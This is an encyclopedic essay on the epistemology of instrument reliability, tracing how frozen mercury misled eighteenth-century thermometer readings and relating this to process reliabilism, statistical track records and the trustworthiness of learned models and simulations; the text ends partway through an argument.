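# Why an instrument's track record may not justify trusting it in new conditions

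## What it means for an instrument to be reliable in a domain

The reliability of instruments is a topic in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and in the philosophy of science. An instrument, broadly defined, is any device or procedure, physical or computational, whose outputs people use to learn about something else. For example, people use the length of the mercury thread in a thermometer to learn how cold the air is. A flight computer that calculates an aircraft's speed from air pressure is also an instrument. Some accounts include computer simulations as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a proposal by the philosopher Ramón Alvarado to treat simulations as instruments, partly because they go through a long period of engineering and checking before anyone knows how good they are.

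Learned models also belong on the list. A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from fitting to examples, rather than from someone writing it by hand. One example is a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, after its makers have fitted it to thousands of pictures labelled by doctors.

An instrument's reliability is the proportion of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of uses, where "correct" means within a stated margin of error. A thermometer that is always off by two degrees is perfectly reliable for a cook who needs the temperature within five degrees, but useless to a chemist who needs it within a tenth of a degree. An instrument's domain is the range of inputs and surrounding conditions over which its reliability holds. Its track record is its known successes and failures in past uses, including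 formal tests. A track record always comes from particular conditions, and the next use may fall outside them without anyone noticing.

### How a mercury thermometer works

A mercury thermometer is a glass bulb of mercury with a narrow tube rising from it. Mercury expands more than glass when heated, so some of the mercury moves up the tube. Because the tube is narrow, even a tiny change in volume visibly moves the mercury.

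The maker calibrates the instrument to turn that movement into degrees. Calibrating means adjusting or checking the instrument against cases whose correct values people know independently. *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), from the laboratory accreditation body IAS, quotes the 2012 international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), which divides calibration into two steps. The first establishes, under specified conditions, how the instrument's indications relate to known standard values. The second uses that relation to get a result from a new indication.

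The maker of a Fahrenheit thermometer marks 32° where the mercury stands in melting ice and 212° where it stands in the steam of boiling water, divides the distance between them into 180 equal parts, and continues the same spacing below 32°. The maker has checked only those two marks. The others are based on the assumption that the mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature.

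That assumption cannot hold for every liquid. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) notes that mercury and alcohol thermometers with the same fixed points can disagree at temperatures between those points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes reproduce a table from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, in which mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agree at 0 °C and 100 °C. But when the mercury thermometer reads 25 °C, the alcohol thermometer reads 22 °C and the water thermometer reads 5 °C. It was unclear which liquid gave the most accurate readings at least until the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers in the 1840s.

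There was some early evidence in mercury's favour. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Mercury*, a chapter of their biography of the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, describe how Cavendish tested the thermometer in the 1760s by mixing hot and cold water. If a weight *H* of water at temperature *h* goes into a weight *C* at temperature *c*, and no heat escapes, the temperature *m* of the mixture should satisfy

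*m*(*H* + *C*) = *hH* + *cC*.

Mixing equal weights of water at 40° and 100° should give water at 70°. A thermometer in the mixture will read 70° if mercury expands in proportion to the heat it takes up, but not if it expands faster at the top of the scale than at the bottom. In Cavendish's experiments with mixtures, measured and computed values agreed to within half a degree. This is decent evidence that the expansion is proportional, but it assumes that water takes up the same amount of heat for every degree, and it covers only temperatures at which water is liquid.

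Mercury has to be liquid too. At about −39 °C it freezes, and in freezing it shrinks by about 1/23 of its bulk without getting any colder. Cavendish, in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783), reckoned that liquid mercury would have to cool by some 500 Fahrenheit degrees to shrink as much. So a bulb of freezing mercury can pull the thread down through hundreds of degrees on the scale while the temperature hardly moves. (The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales cross at −40°, so near this point they give almost the same number. The eighteenth-century readings are in Fahrenheit.)

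### Readings from Siberia and Lapland

In 1733 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, of the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg, began a nine-year survey of Siberia. In January 1735, at Yeniseisk, his thermometer fell to −120°. Birds were dropping out of the air and smoke would not rise from the chimneys, and Gmelin thought the reading proved how cold it was, since a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses" (quoted in Charles Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver*, 1783).

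Others also trusted Gmelin's temperature readings from Siberia. William Watson, in *A Comparison of Different Thermometrical Observations in Sibiria* (1753), told the Royal Society in London that they were "scarce to be doubted", because Gmelin had vouched that he made them "with all possible exactness" and because they matched many others made across Siberia at his direction. Both reasons had some merit, but reading a scale carefully does not correct for frozen mercury, and other mercury thermometers would have gone wrong in the same cold.

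Some of the readings were odd enough to worry Gmelin himself. At Kirenga Fort in November 1737, his thermometer stood at −46° for two days and then, at noon, he found it at −108°. He wrote the figure down, suspected a mistake and ran back to look again, when it read −102°. Within half an hour it had climbed to −19°. Blagden's explanation is that the mercury had frozen and stuck in the tube at −46°. On his account, the thread of mercury melted when the weather turned milder and dropped into the space that the shrunken metal had left in the bulb, so the reading fell to −108° because the air was warming.

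Gmelin also saw gaps between bits of frozen mercury, but he took them for air bubbles and blamed the instrument, or some effect of cold on air in the metal's pores. When an acquaintance at Yakutsk reported that the mercury in his barometer had frozen, Gmelin attributed it to damp. He noted that the same mercury, once dry, stayed liquid when it was even colder by the thermometer's reading, but the thermometer's readings were useless below the freezing point of mercury.

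Watson, in *An Account of a Treatise in Latin, Presented to the Royal Society* (1761), reports the common opinion that mercury would stay fluid in any degree of cold. So when the mercury in some Siberian instruments hardened, people blamed lead or bismuth mixed in with it.

In January 1760, Andrew Hellant, an official in Lapland, moved a thermometer that stood at −61° from the shade into the sun. Within an hour the mercury had dropped into the bulb, past the end of a scale that went down to −238°. He got the same result several times over the next day with fires and warm huts. Although heating the thermometer made the mercury fall, he did not doubt that it was measuring the temperature of the air. Blagden is rather hard on him for this, pointing out that people in the district were driving reindeer in the open for an hour or two at a time, and that a place where the thermometer had never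 gone below −40° was unlikely to turn hundreds of degrees colder in one winter. Both points are fair, but Blagden was writing after others had found the explanation.

### Braun, Hutchins and Cavendish

Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, discovered that mercury freezes while trying to see how far he could cool a thermometer. On 14 December 1759, with the air at −34°, he used a mixture of nitric acid and pounded ice. The mercury fell to −69°, already a record, and he nearly stopped there. When his ice ran out, he used snow instead, and the readings fell to −100°, −244° and −352°. Thinking that the thermometer must have broken, he took it out and found the glass intact and the mercury immovable, as it remained for twelve minutes. Eleven days later he broke a bulb open and found a lump of shining metal that spread under a pestle.

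Braun never worked out where on the scale the mercury froze. He knew that mercury contracts as it freezes, yet he still read the contraction as a drop in temperature, and according to Jungnickel and McCormmach he was confident that the freezing point lay no higher than −346°. It puzzled him that his alcohol thermometers sank much less than the mercury ones in the same mixtures. Blagden remarks that if Braun had started with an alcohol thermometer, he might well have missed the discovery, because it would have sunk only a few degrees and he would probably have given up.

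Thomas Hutchins, governor of the Hudson's Bay Company's post at Albany Fort, repeated Braun's experiments in 1775 and ran into the same problem. The chemist Joseph Black in Edinburgh and Cavendish in London independently found the solution. Both knew that a liquid stays at one temperature from the moment it begins to freeze until all of it is solid. Water does this, and Cavendish had seen melted tin and lead do the same when he kept thermometers in them.

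So he had a small mercury thermometer made with its bulb inside a glass cylinder of mercury, and the cylinder went into the freezing mixture. While the mercury in the cylinder is part solid and part liquid, the thermometer cannot stand noticeably above the freezing point, because freezing metal surrounds it, or noticeably below, because some of that metal is still liquid. Its own mercury should therefore stay liquid and its reading should still be good. A second mercury thermometer went directly into the mixture for comparison.

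Black and Hutchins, in *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* (1783), give the readings for the first trial, on 15 December 1781:

| Time by the watch | Thermometer in the freezing mixture | Thermometer inside the cylinder of mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 9:22:00 | −25° | −23° |
| 9:31:00 | −60° | −40° |
| 9:34:35 | −200° | −40° |
| 9:37:07 | −300° | −40° |
| 9:41:19 | −400° | −40° |
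| 9:45:00 | −448° | −40° |
| 9:54:00 | −448° | −40° |

Alcohol thermometers measured the mixture at only about two and a half degrees below the freezing point of mercury, so some 400 of those 448 degrees came from the mercury contracting as it froze.

In the fourth to seventh experiments, however, the enclosed thermometer froze as well, and in one its reading fell to −79°. Cavendish's explanation was that mercury, like water, can cool a few degrees below its freezing point before it starts to solidify, and that the mercury in the cylinder had done so while the mercury in the thermometer froze. Hutchins later avoided this by dipping a thermometer into frozen mercury that was beginning to melt, and it again read −40°.

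Finally, when the thermometers came back to London, Cavendish and four others checked their calibration in boiling water and melting ice. One thermometer read 215.3° in boiling water instead of 212°, so about 183 of its degrees equaled 180 true ones. The 72 degrees it marked between 32° and −40° were therefore only 70⅔ true degrees, which put mercury's freezing point at −38⅔°, or −39° when rounded. The modern figure is about −38.0 °F, so the unrounded result was off by less than one degree.

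The correction assumes that mercury keeps contracting evenly below the melting point of ice, and nobody had a fixed point in that range to check it against. According to NYU's notes on *Inventing Temperature*, the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point in 1837 with a thermocouple, which uses an electric current to determine temperature, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Pouillet's figure is a little too cold, but it is far from Braun's.

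By 1795, mercury's freezing point had long been a standard. *Observations on the best methods of producing artificial cold*, a paper published that year in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, describes it as being as well determined as the freezing point of water. Mercury thermometers still froze, but their users now knew at what reading to switch to alcohol thermometers.

### Three ways to leave a domain

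An instrument can leave its domain because the input goes out of range, the surroundings change, or the instrument itself changes. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, which covers metrologists' official vocabulary, lists separate terms for these: "measuring interval" (the range of values an instrument can measure), "rated operating condition" and "influence quantity" (which concern the surroundings), and "instrumental drift" (a gradual change in the instrument).

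Cold that freezes mercury is outside a mercury thermometer's range, and the readings can then differ widely. On the morning of 26 January 1782, without any freezing mixture, four of Hutchins's mercury thermometers stood at −103°, −80°, −42½° and −42° in the same weather. How far a frozen thermometer falls depends on how much of its mercury has solidified and where the thread has stuck. Someone with only the thermometer that read −80° would have seen nothing wrong, because −80° is an ordinary mark on the scale.

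Cavendish encountered the effect of surroundings in February 1783, when he froze mercury at his house in Hampstead and measured the temperature of the freezing mixture with an alcohol thermometer. It read −30°. Alcohol can measure temperatures that low, and the bulb was as cold as the mixture. But a column of alcohol 155 degrees long stood above the mixture, in room air about 55 degrees warmer than the bulb, so it had not shrunk as much as it should have. Cavendish assumed that alcohol changes by 1/1700 of its volume per degree, which makes the error 55 × 155 / 1700, or about 5 degrees. If the whole thermometer had been as cold as the mixture, it would have read about −35°.

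Gmelin checked his thermometer for changes. When he reached or left a place, he would put it in boiling water, see whether the mercury rose to the proper mark, and add fresh mercury if it fell short. (Blagden infers that the tubes were open at the top.) This was a sensible way to detect lost mercury, but it couldn't show whether the mercury would freeze in severe cold, because a thermometer that will fail at −39° still works normally in boiling water.

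A learned model can leave its domain in the same ways. The program that sorts photographs of moles may receive a picture of a disease that was not in its training examples, the clinic may buy a camera that renders colours differently, or the makers may release an update that changes the program. The term "changed conditions" covers only differences between past and present use that affect whether the instrument is right. Moving a thermometer from a white room to a green one doesn't count, because the colour of the room doesn't affect its accuracy.

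### Reliability as an average over conditions

Take an instrument that is right 99% of the time in ordinary conditions and 40% of the time in unusual ones. If unusual conditions make up a share *p* of its uses, its overall reliability is

*R* = 0.99(1 − *p*) + 0.40*p* = 0.99 − 0.59*p*.

*R* is 98.4% when *p* is 1% and 69.5% when *p* is 50%. The instrument and its accuracy in each kind of condition are the same in both cases, so the difference in *R* comes entirely from the mix of uses.

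A high average can also hide where the errors are. In 10,000 uses, the instrument makes about 99 errors in the 9,900 ordinary uses and 60 in the 100 unusual ones, so more than a third of the errors come from 1% of the uses. A tester who looks only at the total could not tell this instrument from one that is right 98.4% of the time in both kinds of use. A short test might miss the weakness, because 100 uses picked at random have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including no unusual ones.

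Unusual conditions can also cluster. Hellant had kept observations in Lapland for 23 years without seeing a thermometer fall low enough to suggest frozen mercury, and then a cold spell kept the mercury frozen for three days. The thermometer's average accuracy over all those years would have been very high, but a poor guide to its accuracy during those three days.

A user of a mercury thermometer may have a long record of good readings when he takes a new one in great cold. A process reliabilist holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows why the process is reliable, and so might say that a good enough record entitles him to trust the new reading. Someone else might first ask what happens to mercury in great cold, or what an alcohol thermometer showed when he hung it alongside.

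## The view that a good record can be enough

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Philosophers had often assumed that anyone with a justified belief knows it is justified and can say why. By that standard, someone who reads −10° off a thermometer without knowing why thermometers should be trusted is not justified in believing that it is −10° outside. Goldman does not assume this. He argues that a justified belief must get its status from somewhere, but that the source need not be an argument or a reason the believer has in mind.

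Goldman reaches his own account by rejecting others. One of them holds that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. As a counterexample, Goldman imagines Humperdink, who takes logic lessons from Elmer Fraud. Fraud teaches him that any statement made up of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink encounters a statement with 40 alternatives, the seventh of which is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule, without noticing that "I exist" guarantees its truth. Nobody can believe this statement and be wrong, since only someone who exists can believe anything. Yet Humperdink's belief is clearly unjustified, because he reached it in a bad way. Goldman concludes that justification depends on what causes and sustains a belief.

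Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, and people regard the beliefs they produce as unjustified. Sight, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs. Goldman therefore holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. If someone infers the belief from other beliefs, those must be justified too. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable the process must be, only that it can fall short of 100% but must be well above 50%.

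Goldman's principle doesn't require the believer to understand the process. This is easiest to accept for eyesight. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even though she knows nothing about retinas. If justification required knowledge of the mechanism, hardly anyone in history would have had a justified belief about what was in front of them. An instrument can be part of the same sort of process. If a person forms beliefs about temperature by reading a thermometer, and most of those beliefs are true, the principle covers them.

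Asking for more may also lead to a regress. If someone must know that a process is reliable before she may trust it, she needs a second process to give her that knowledge, and she must know that the second process is reliable too. Process reliabilism avoids this regress because it requires only that the first process be reliable.

Strictly speaking, then, reliability justifies the belief, and a track record is only evidence of reliability. An instrument can have a good record without being reliable, and vice versa. The encyclopedia distinguishes a frequency sense of "reliable", which is about how often a process yields true beliefs in the actual world, from a propensity sense, which also covers what would happen in other possible circumstances. A mercury thermometer that is only ever used in Naples may be perfectly reliable in the frequency sense. Whether it is reliable in the propensity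 sense depends on whether the circumstances that count include a Siberian winter cold enough to freeze mercury.

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to process reliabilism with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, but BonJour thinks Norman obviously isn't justified in holding it.

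Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on what they know of their track records. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so Norman's belief strikes them as unjustified even when the story assures them that his power is reliable. This explains why people reach that verdict but doesn't quite settle whether it is correct. Suppose that Norman had written down his last 300 hunches about the President's whereabouts, checked each against the next day's newspaper and found them all correct. He would still have no idea how he does it, but it would be much harder to argue that he was unjustified in believing the 301st. It seems that the original Norman looks foolish more because he lacks a record than because he lacks a mechanism.

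### What 300 successes show

Statistics can put a figure on what such a record is worth. Let *p* be the unknown chance that an instrument fails on any one use. If the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one makes no difference to the chances of the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 uses this gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 uses without a failure |
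|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

After a clean run of 300, a failure rate of 2% is very hard to believe, while a rate of 0.1% would be no surprise. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the failure rate that would have given such a run only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, *p* is 0.99%. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 uses and 0.1% for 3,000. This approximation comes from taking logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*.

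The "95% confidence" attached to this bound means that, whatever an instrument's true failure rate, a test of this kind has at most a 5% chance of putting the bound below that rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular instrument fails less than 1% of the time. That probability would also depend on what one had reason to think before the test. A single failure does not make the record worthless, since one failure in 300 uses raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

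The great attraction of this reasoning is how little it needs. The same arithmetic applies to a thermometer, a drug and a computer program with millions of adjustable numbers, and the tester doesn't need a list of the ways in which the instrument might go wrong. Suppose that some condition nobody has ever thought of makes an instrument fail every time, and that this condition is present in 2% of uses. The test will almost certainly expose the problem anyway. If Gmelin had been able to compare 300 of his Siberian readings, picked at random from the whole year, with the true temperatures, he would have discovered that his thermometer was unreliable there without ever learning that mercury freezes. (Finding out the true temperatures would have been the hard part.)

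But the guarantee holds only if the next use comes from the same mix of cases as the 300. The test can easily miss a condition that is rare at the time, in which case the 300 successes don't show how the instrument will perform if that condition becomes common. The results may also not be independent. For example, 300 readings from one thermometer on one mild afternoon provide little more evidence than a single reading.

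A tester can sometimes nearly meet the guarantee's requirements. For example, a clinic testing a program that sorts photographs of moles can draw 300 photographs at random from last year's files, each from a different patient, and compare the program's answers with what doctors eventually found. The clinic then has to assume only that next year's patients and cameras will be like last year's.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

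Medicine routinely relies on evidence of this kind, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that it is right to. He was responding to people who thought that doctors should avoid learned models that nobody can explain, even if the alternatives are less accurate. They held medicine to the standard of structural engineering, where the physics of loads and materials is understood well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. London thinks that this overrates what doctors know. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. When he wrote, they had been giving patients lithium to steady their moods for half a century, and why it helps was still uncertain.

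Aristotle noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only theory. London's more telling examples are theories that seemed convincing and did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing as much of the breast as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who took neither. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although someone had a reason to expect each of them to work.

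These cases show that a plausible mechanism can't replace a trial. They don't show that knowing the true mechanism would add nothing to a trial, and London doesn't claim this. He argues that careful testing is more reliable than reasoning from causes when knowledge of those causes is patchy. He also notes that testing has limits, because patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials in age or other illnesses, and doctors then adjust the treatment using judgement that no trial has checked.

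He discusses a well-known case in which a good record could have misled people. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their death rate. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who could go home, it would have sent away patients who badly needed to stay. Caruana's group gave up some accuracy for a model whose rules they could read and correct.

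London replies that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard care, which was what its data covered. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without that care. He wants regulators to approve each model only for the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and developers to look for the limits beyond which it stops being accurate. This rule is sensible, but somebody still has to notice that "risk of death" means something different in the test than in use. Here people noticed because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

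Whether to require explanations from medical programs is still disputed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds compelling reasons to discourage unexplained programs that act on their own, but not to reject all unexplained medical programs.

### Computational reliabilism

For large computer simulations, an explanation may be impossible to obtain. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that affects whether its output can be trusted. A thermometer is opaque in this sense to most of its owners, but they could look up how it works. A simulation may run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so Humphreys considers the opacity of such programs essential, meaning that human beings, given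 their nature, cannot remove it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, respond with what they call computational reliabilism. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they credit to Goldman, if a reliable espresso machine makes you a good cup today and you still have the machine tomorrow, you can expect another good cup, even if you have never opened the machine. One lucky cup from a bad machine gives you no reason to expect another. They add that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal, and their argument depends heavily on that last condition.

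Durán and Formanek don't think Goldman's version is enough for science, however. On his account, it makes no difference whether anyone can show that a process is reliable, but scientists work hard to show it. Suppose researchers simulate how neighbourhoods become segregated, using a random-number generator to set the residents' starting positions. If the generator is faulty, they can't trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. So Durán and Formanek want reasons for thinking a simulation is reliable, and they want those reasons to stand up to examination.

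They look for such reasons in four places, beginning with verification and validation. Verifying a simulation means checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validating it means comparing its results with observations of the real system. Researchers can also use robustness analysis, which involves looking for results that several differently built models share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues, for example, simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with one model that represented individual people and another that treated each local population as evenly mixed. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both. The share of the population that fell ill was 5 to 10% larger in the second model, which the researchers attributed to the assumption of even mixing. The agreement on timing is encouraging, but it can't show that the initial conditions were right,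 because both models used the same ones.

A technique's history of success and failure is further evidence of whether it is reliable, because programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't. But Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. They also include expert judgement, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, though climate scientists have to rely on it where observations are scarce. So a track record in the ordinary sense is only part of what they ask for.

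Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to learned models. He sorts the outside signs of reliability, which he calls reliability indicators, into technical performance, sound scientific practice and acceptance by the wider communities that debate and test a program's results. To show that accuracy alone is not enough, he uses a 2016 program by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. They fitted it to about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. When Wu and Zhang fitted it again with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of the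 method.

Durán objects that the program has no connection with anything people know about crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and a program that measures the distance between the eyes doesn't account for them. However well it sorts the photographs, its output doesn't justify believing that a stranger is a criminal.

Durán's conclusion is surely right, but a defender of track records could reach it too, because the score comes from one collection of photographs, which isn't a random sample of the people on whom the police might use the program. The demand for sound scientific practice adds a reason to suspect in advance that the score won't hold for those people.

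Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that gave doctors advice on cancer patients. It had been a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the best diagnosis of the local doctors. (Agreeing with the local doctors is not quite the same as being right, and Durán adds that critics have found many of IBM's claims for the system exaggerated.)

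Durán describes these signs as external to the algorithm because they don't depend on following its inner workings. That description fits some of them poorly. Somebody has to examine a program's code or prove things about it to verify it, and an expert who judges whether a model's assumptions suit a problem draws on knowledge of the model. The user may not need this knowledge, but somebody else does. Each sign also needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of support ends.

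One response is that trust needs no support to begin with. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in the 1990s that people are entitled to rely on their senses and on what others tell them, other things being equal, because most of what they know depends on it. He applied the idea to computer-assisted mathematical proofs, and others extended it to simulations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on simulations describes. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms (2014) argued that the grounds for trusting the experts, methods and mathematics behind a simulation are also grounds for trusting its results. Claus Beisbart (2017) argued that we may assume simulations work, much as we do with testimony. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado objected in 2019 that a simulation doesn't simply inherit the certainty of the mathematics in it, because its makers have also had to approximate and adjust.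 Alvarado adds that complex simulations are often new, or put together in new ways, and so untested. Trust in the makers also doesn't automatically extend to what they make. Even though the rules of mathematics are sound, people want to see a mathematician's past work before trusting that mathematician. This is a good argument against trust by default, but not against relying on a track record, which is what people check in the mathematician's case.

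### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys had given up on making scientific computing transparent and accepted that its users would have to rely on something like a high proportion of correct results. But in a 2020 video he argued that this proportion leaves out how serious the errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a facial recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects but then picks out an innocent person. A single error among thousands of correct results hardly changes the proportion, but on Humphreys's view an error this bad can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

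Part of the worry is about how much harm errors do. An instrument that errs once in 1,000 uses and does 1,000 units of harm each time does a hundred times as much harm per use as one that errs once in 100 uses and does one unit each time. Anyone deciding whether to use an instrument should consider this harm, which the proportion of correct outputs doesn't measure. The harm is a reason to be careful with a reliable instrument, but it doesn't make the instrument less reliable.

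Humphreys also says that a serious enough error can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". The error may reveal a problem that was there all along. When Hellant carried his thermometer into the sun in Lapland, the mercury fell. After 23 years of ordinary readings, one strange result had almost no statistical weight. But a thermometer whose mercury falls as it warms up is no longer measuring temperature, so the result should have cast doubt on every other reading he took in that cold spell. A tally of successes and failures can't support this kind of inference, because it treats all failures alike.

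Durán grants that the problem is real, and first separates random errors from systematic ones. Sometimes a program goes wrong because of a passing glitch, which he calls "epistemic bad luck". He proposes to test for this by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same grave error comes back, chance is an unlikely explanation and something is wrong with the system. If the error was a one-off, users can continue to consider the program reliable.

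This test will excuse fewer errors than one might hope. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so their errors will usually recur on a second run. There may also be no second run, as Durán accepts about the software failure that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket.

For systematic errors, his advice depends on what was wrong with the original grounds for trust. A face-recognition program's good record may come from uncovered faces. If people start wearing masks during a pandemic, users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers have adapted the program, just as people stop relying on their eyes in fog and start again when it clears. In other cases, such as the program for recognising criminals, the grounds were bad from the start, and users should abandon those grounds once better ones are available.

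There may also be a gap that nobody noticed. NarxCare, a system that doctors use to spot misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. For such cases, Durán says that doctors should compare an alarming output with the patient's medical history, and that the wider community should debate how far to trust the system.

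This is reasonable advice, but much of it applies only after something has gone wrong. Masks are an easy case because anyone can see them and guess that they matter to a program that analyzes faces. Gmelin could tell that it was extraordinarily cold, but he did not know that such cold was a reason to stop trusting a thermometer, so a rule to suspend trust when the relevant conditions changed would not have helped him.

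Durán also worries that Humphreys's standard would rule out almost every algorithm, since all algorithms make errors and some of those errors will be grave. He gives the example of BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical research and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug turned out to be effective, but it also makes patients more vulnerable to some other viruses, which can be particularly harmful to people with weak immune systems. Durán doesn't think this makes BenevolentAI unreliable, because its recommendation holds for everyone else.

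That seems fair to BenevolentAI, but the move is risky in general. As the philosopher Stefan Buijsman has argued, a claim of reliability needs a stated range of cases. If people can narrow that range after every failure, any instrument will count as reliable. Even Gmelin's thermometer would count as reliable if extreme cold were excluded.

### Errors in software

John Symons and Jack Horner argued in 2014 that the usual statistics of error don't fit software. Symons and Alvarado explain why in *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016). Programs are full of instructions of the form "if this is the case, do one thing; otherwise, do another", and a mistake in one branch can leave the others unaffected. If a thermometer is right at 20° and at 30°, it is probably right at 25° too, because mercury doesn't do anything unusual in between. But a program that is right at both temperatures may be wildly wrong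 at 25° if a faulty line runs only there.

Nobody can test every path through a typical scientific program. Each conditional instruction can double the number of paths, and Symons and Alvarado estimate that there is about one for every ten lines of code. A program of 1,000 lines would then have 100 of them and up to 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing that many at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and scientific programs often run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Testing modules separately helps only up to a point, because it doesn't cover the combinations of their paths. Two modules with 1,000 paths each take 2,000 tests on their own, but there are a million ways to go through one and then the other.

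So testing has to rely on samples, and Symons and Horner deny that testers can infer from a sample how errors are distributed over the rest of the program. Standard methods assume that the distribution is at least partly random. That is reasonable for many natural systems, but in software nobody can rule out that the errors have a systematic cause, such as a programmer's misunderstanding that affects every line dealing with leap years. The encyclopedia's article on simulations points out that this is awkward for computational reliabilism, because if the theory relies on a program's rate of success, it needs the statistics that Symons and Horner question.

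The 3/*n* bound still holds, though, at least mathematically, because it assumes nothing about how errors are spread over a program. It does require test cases to be chosen at random from the uses that people will actually make of the program. If all the errors are on a single path, and 2% of uses take that path, then at least one of 300 randomly chosen uses will almost certainly take it. Errors on a path that nobody takes don't add to the failure rate.

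In practice, testers seldom choose their cases this way. They write tests for the situations they have thought of, often before the program has any users. Later the data change, or people find a new purpose for the program, and a path through the code that almost no one used last year becomes the usual one. There is also much less reason with software than with many physical instruments to expect that a small change in conditions will cause only a small change in accuracy. Even with physical instruments this expectation can fail, as freezing mercury shows.

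Formal verification can help because it can prove, without running a program, that every path through it meets the specification. But the specification may be wrong about the world.

Even with perfect random sampling, testing becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, all under the conditions of real flights. A thousand computers running day and night would take more than 340 years.

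## The view that users must know how the instrument works

Some philosophers think that trust in an instrument requires process knowledge, however long and good the instrument's record. Process knowledge is knowledge of how an instrument turns its inputs into outputs, and of what that depends on. For example, nobody tests a flight computer for three billion hours before it flies, so anyone who believes that it fails less than once in a billion hours must be relying partly on what its makers know about its design. These philosophers worry mainly that conditions can change without the user noticing.

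### The argument from undetected change

The argument goes like this:

1. A track record covers only some of the conditions in which people might use an instrument.
2. Whether the instrument is right depends partly on factors that stayed fixed throughout the record.
3. Only process knowledge shows which factors these are.
4. So a user who has only the record cannot tell when one of them has changed.

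Because of the second step, a long record may be no better than a short one. Suppose a thermometer's owner is considering two hypotheses. On hypothesis *A*, mercury contracts evenly however cold it gets. On hypothesis *B*, it contracts evenly down to about −38 °F and then freezes. By Bayes's theorem, a set of readings *E* changes the odds between them as follows:

P(*A*|*E*) / P(*B*|*E*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*E*|*A*) / P(*E*|*B*)]

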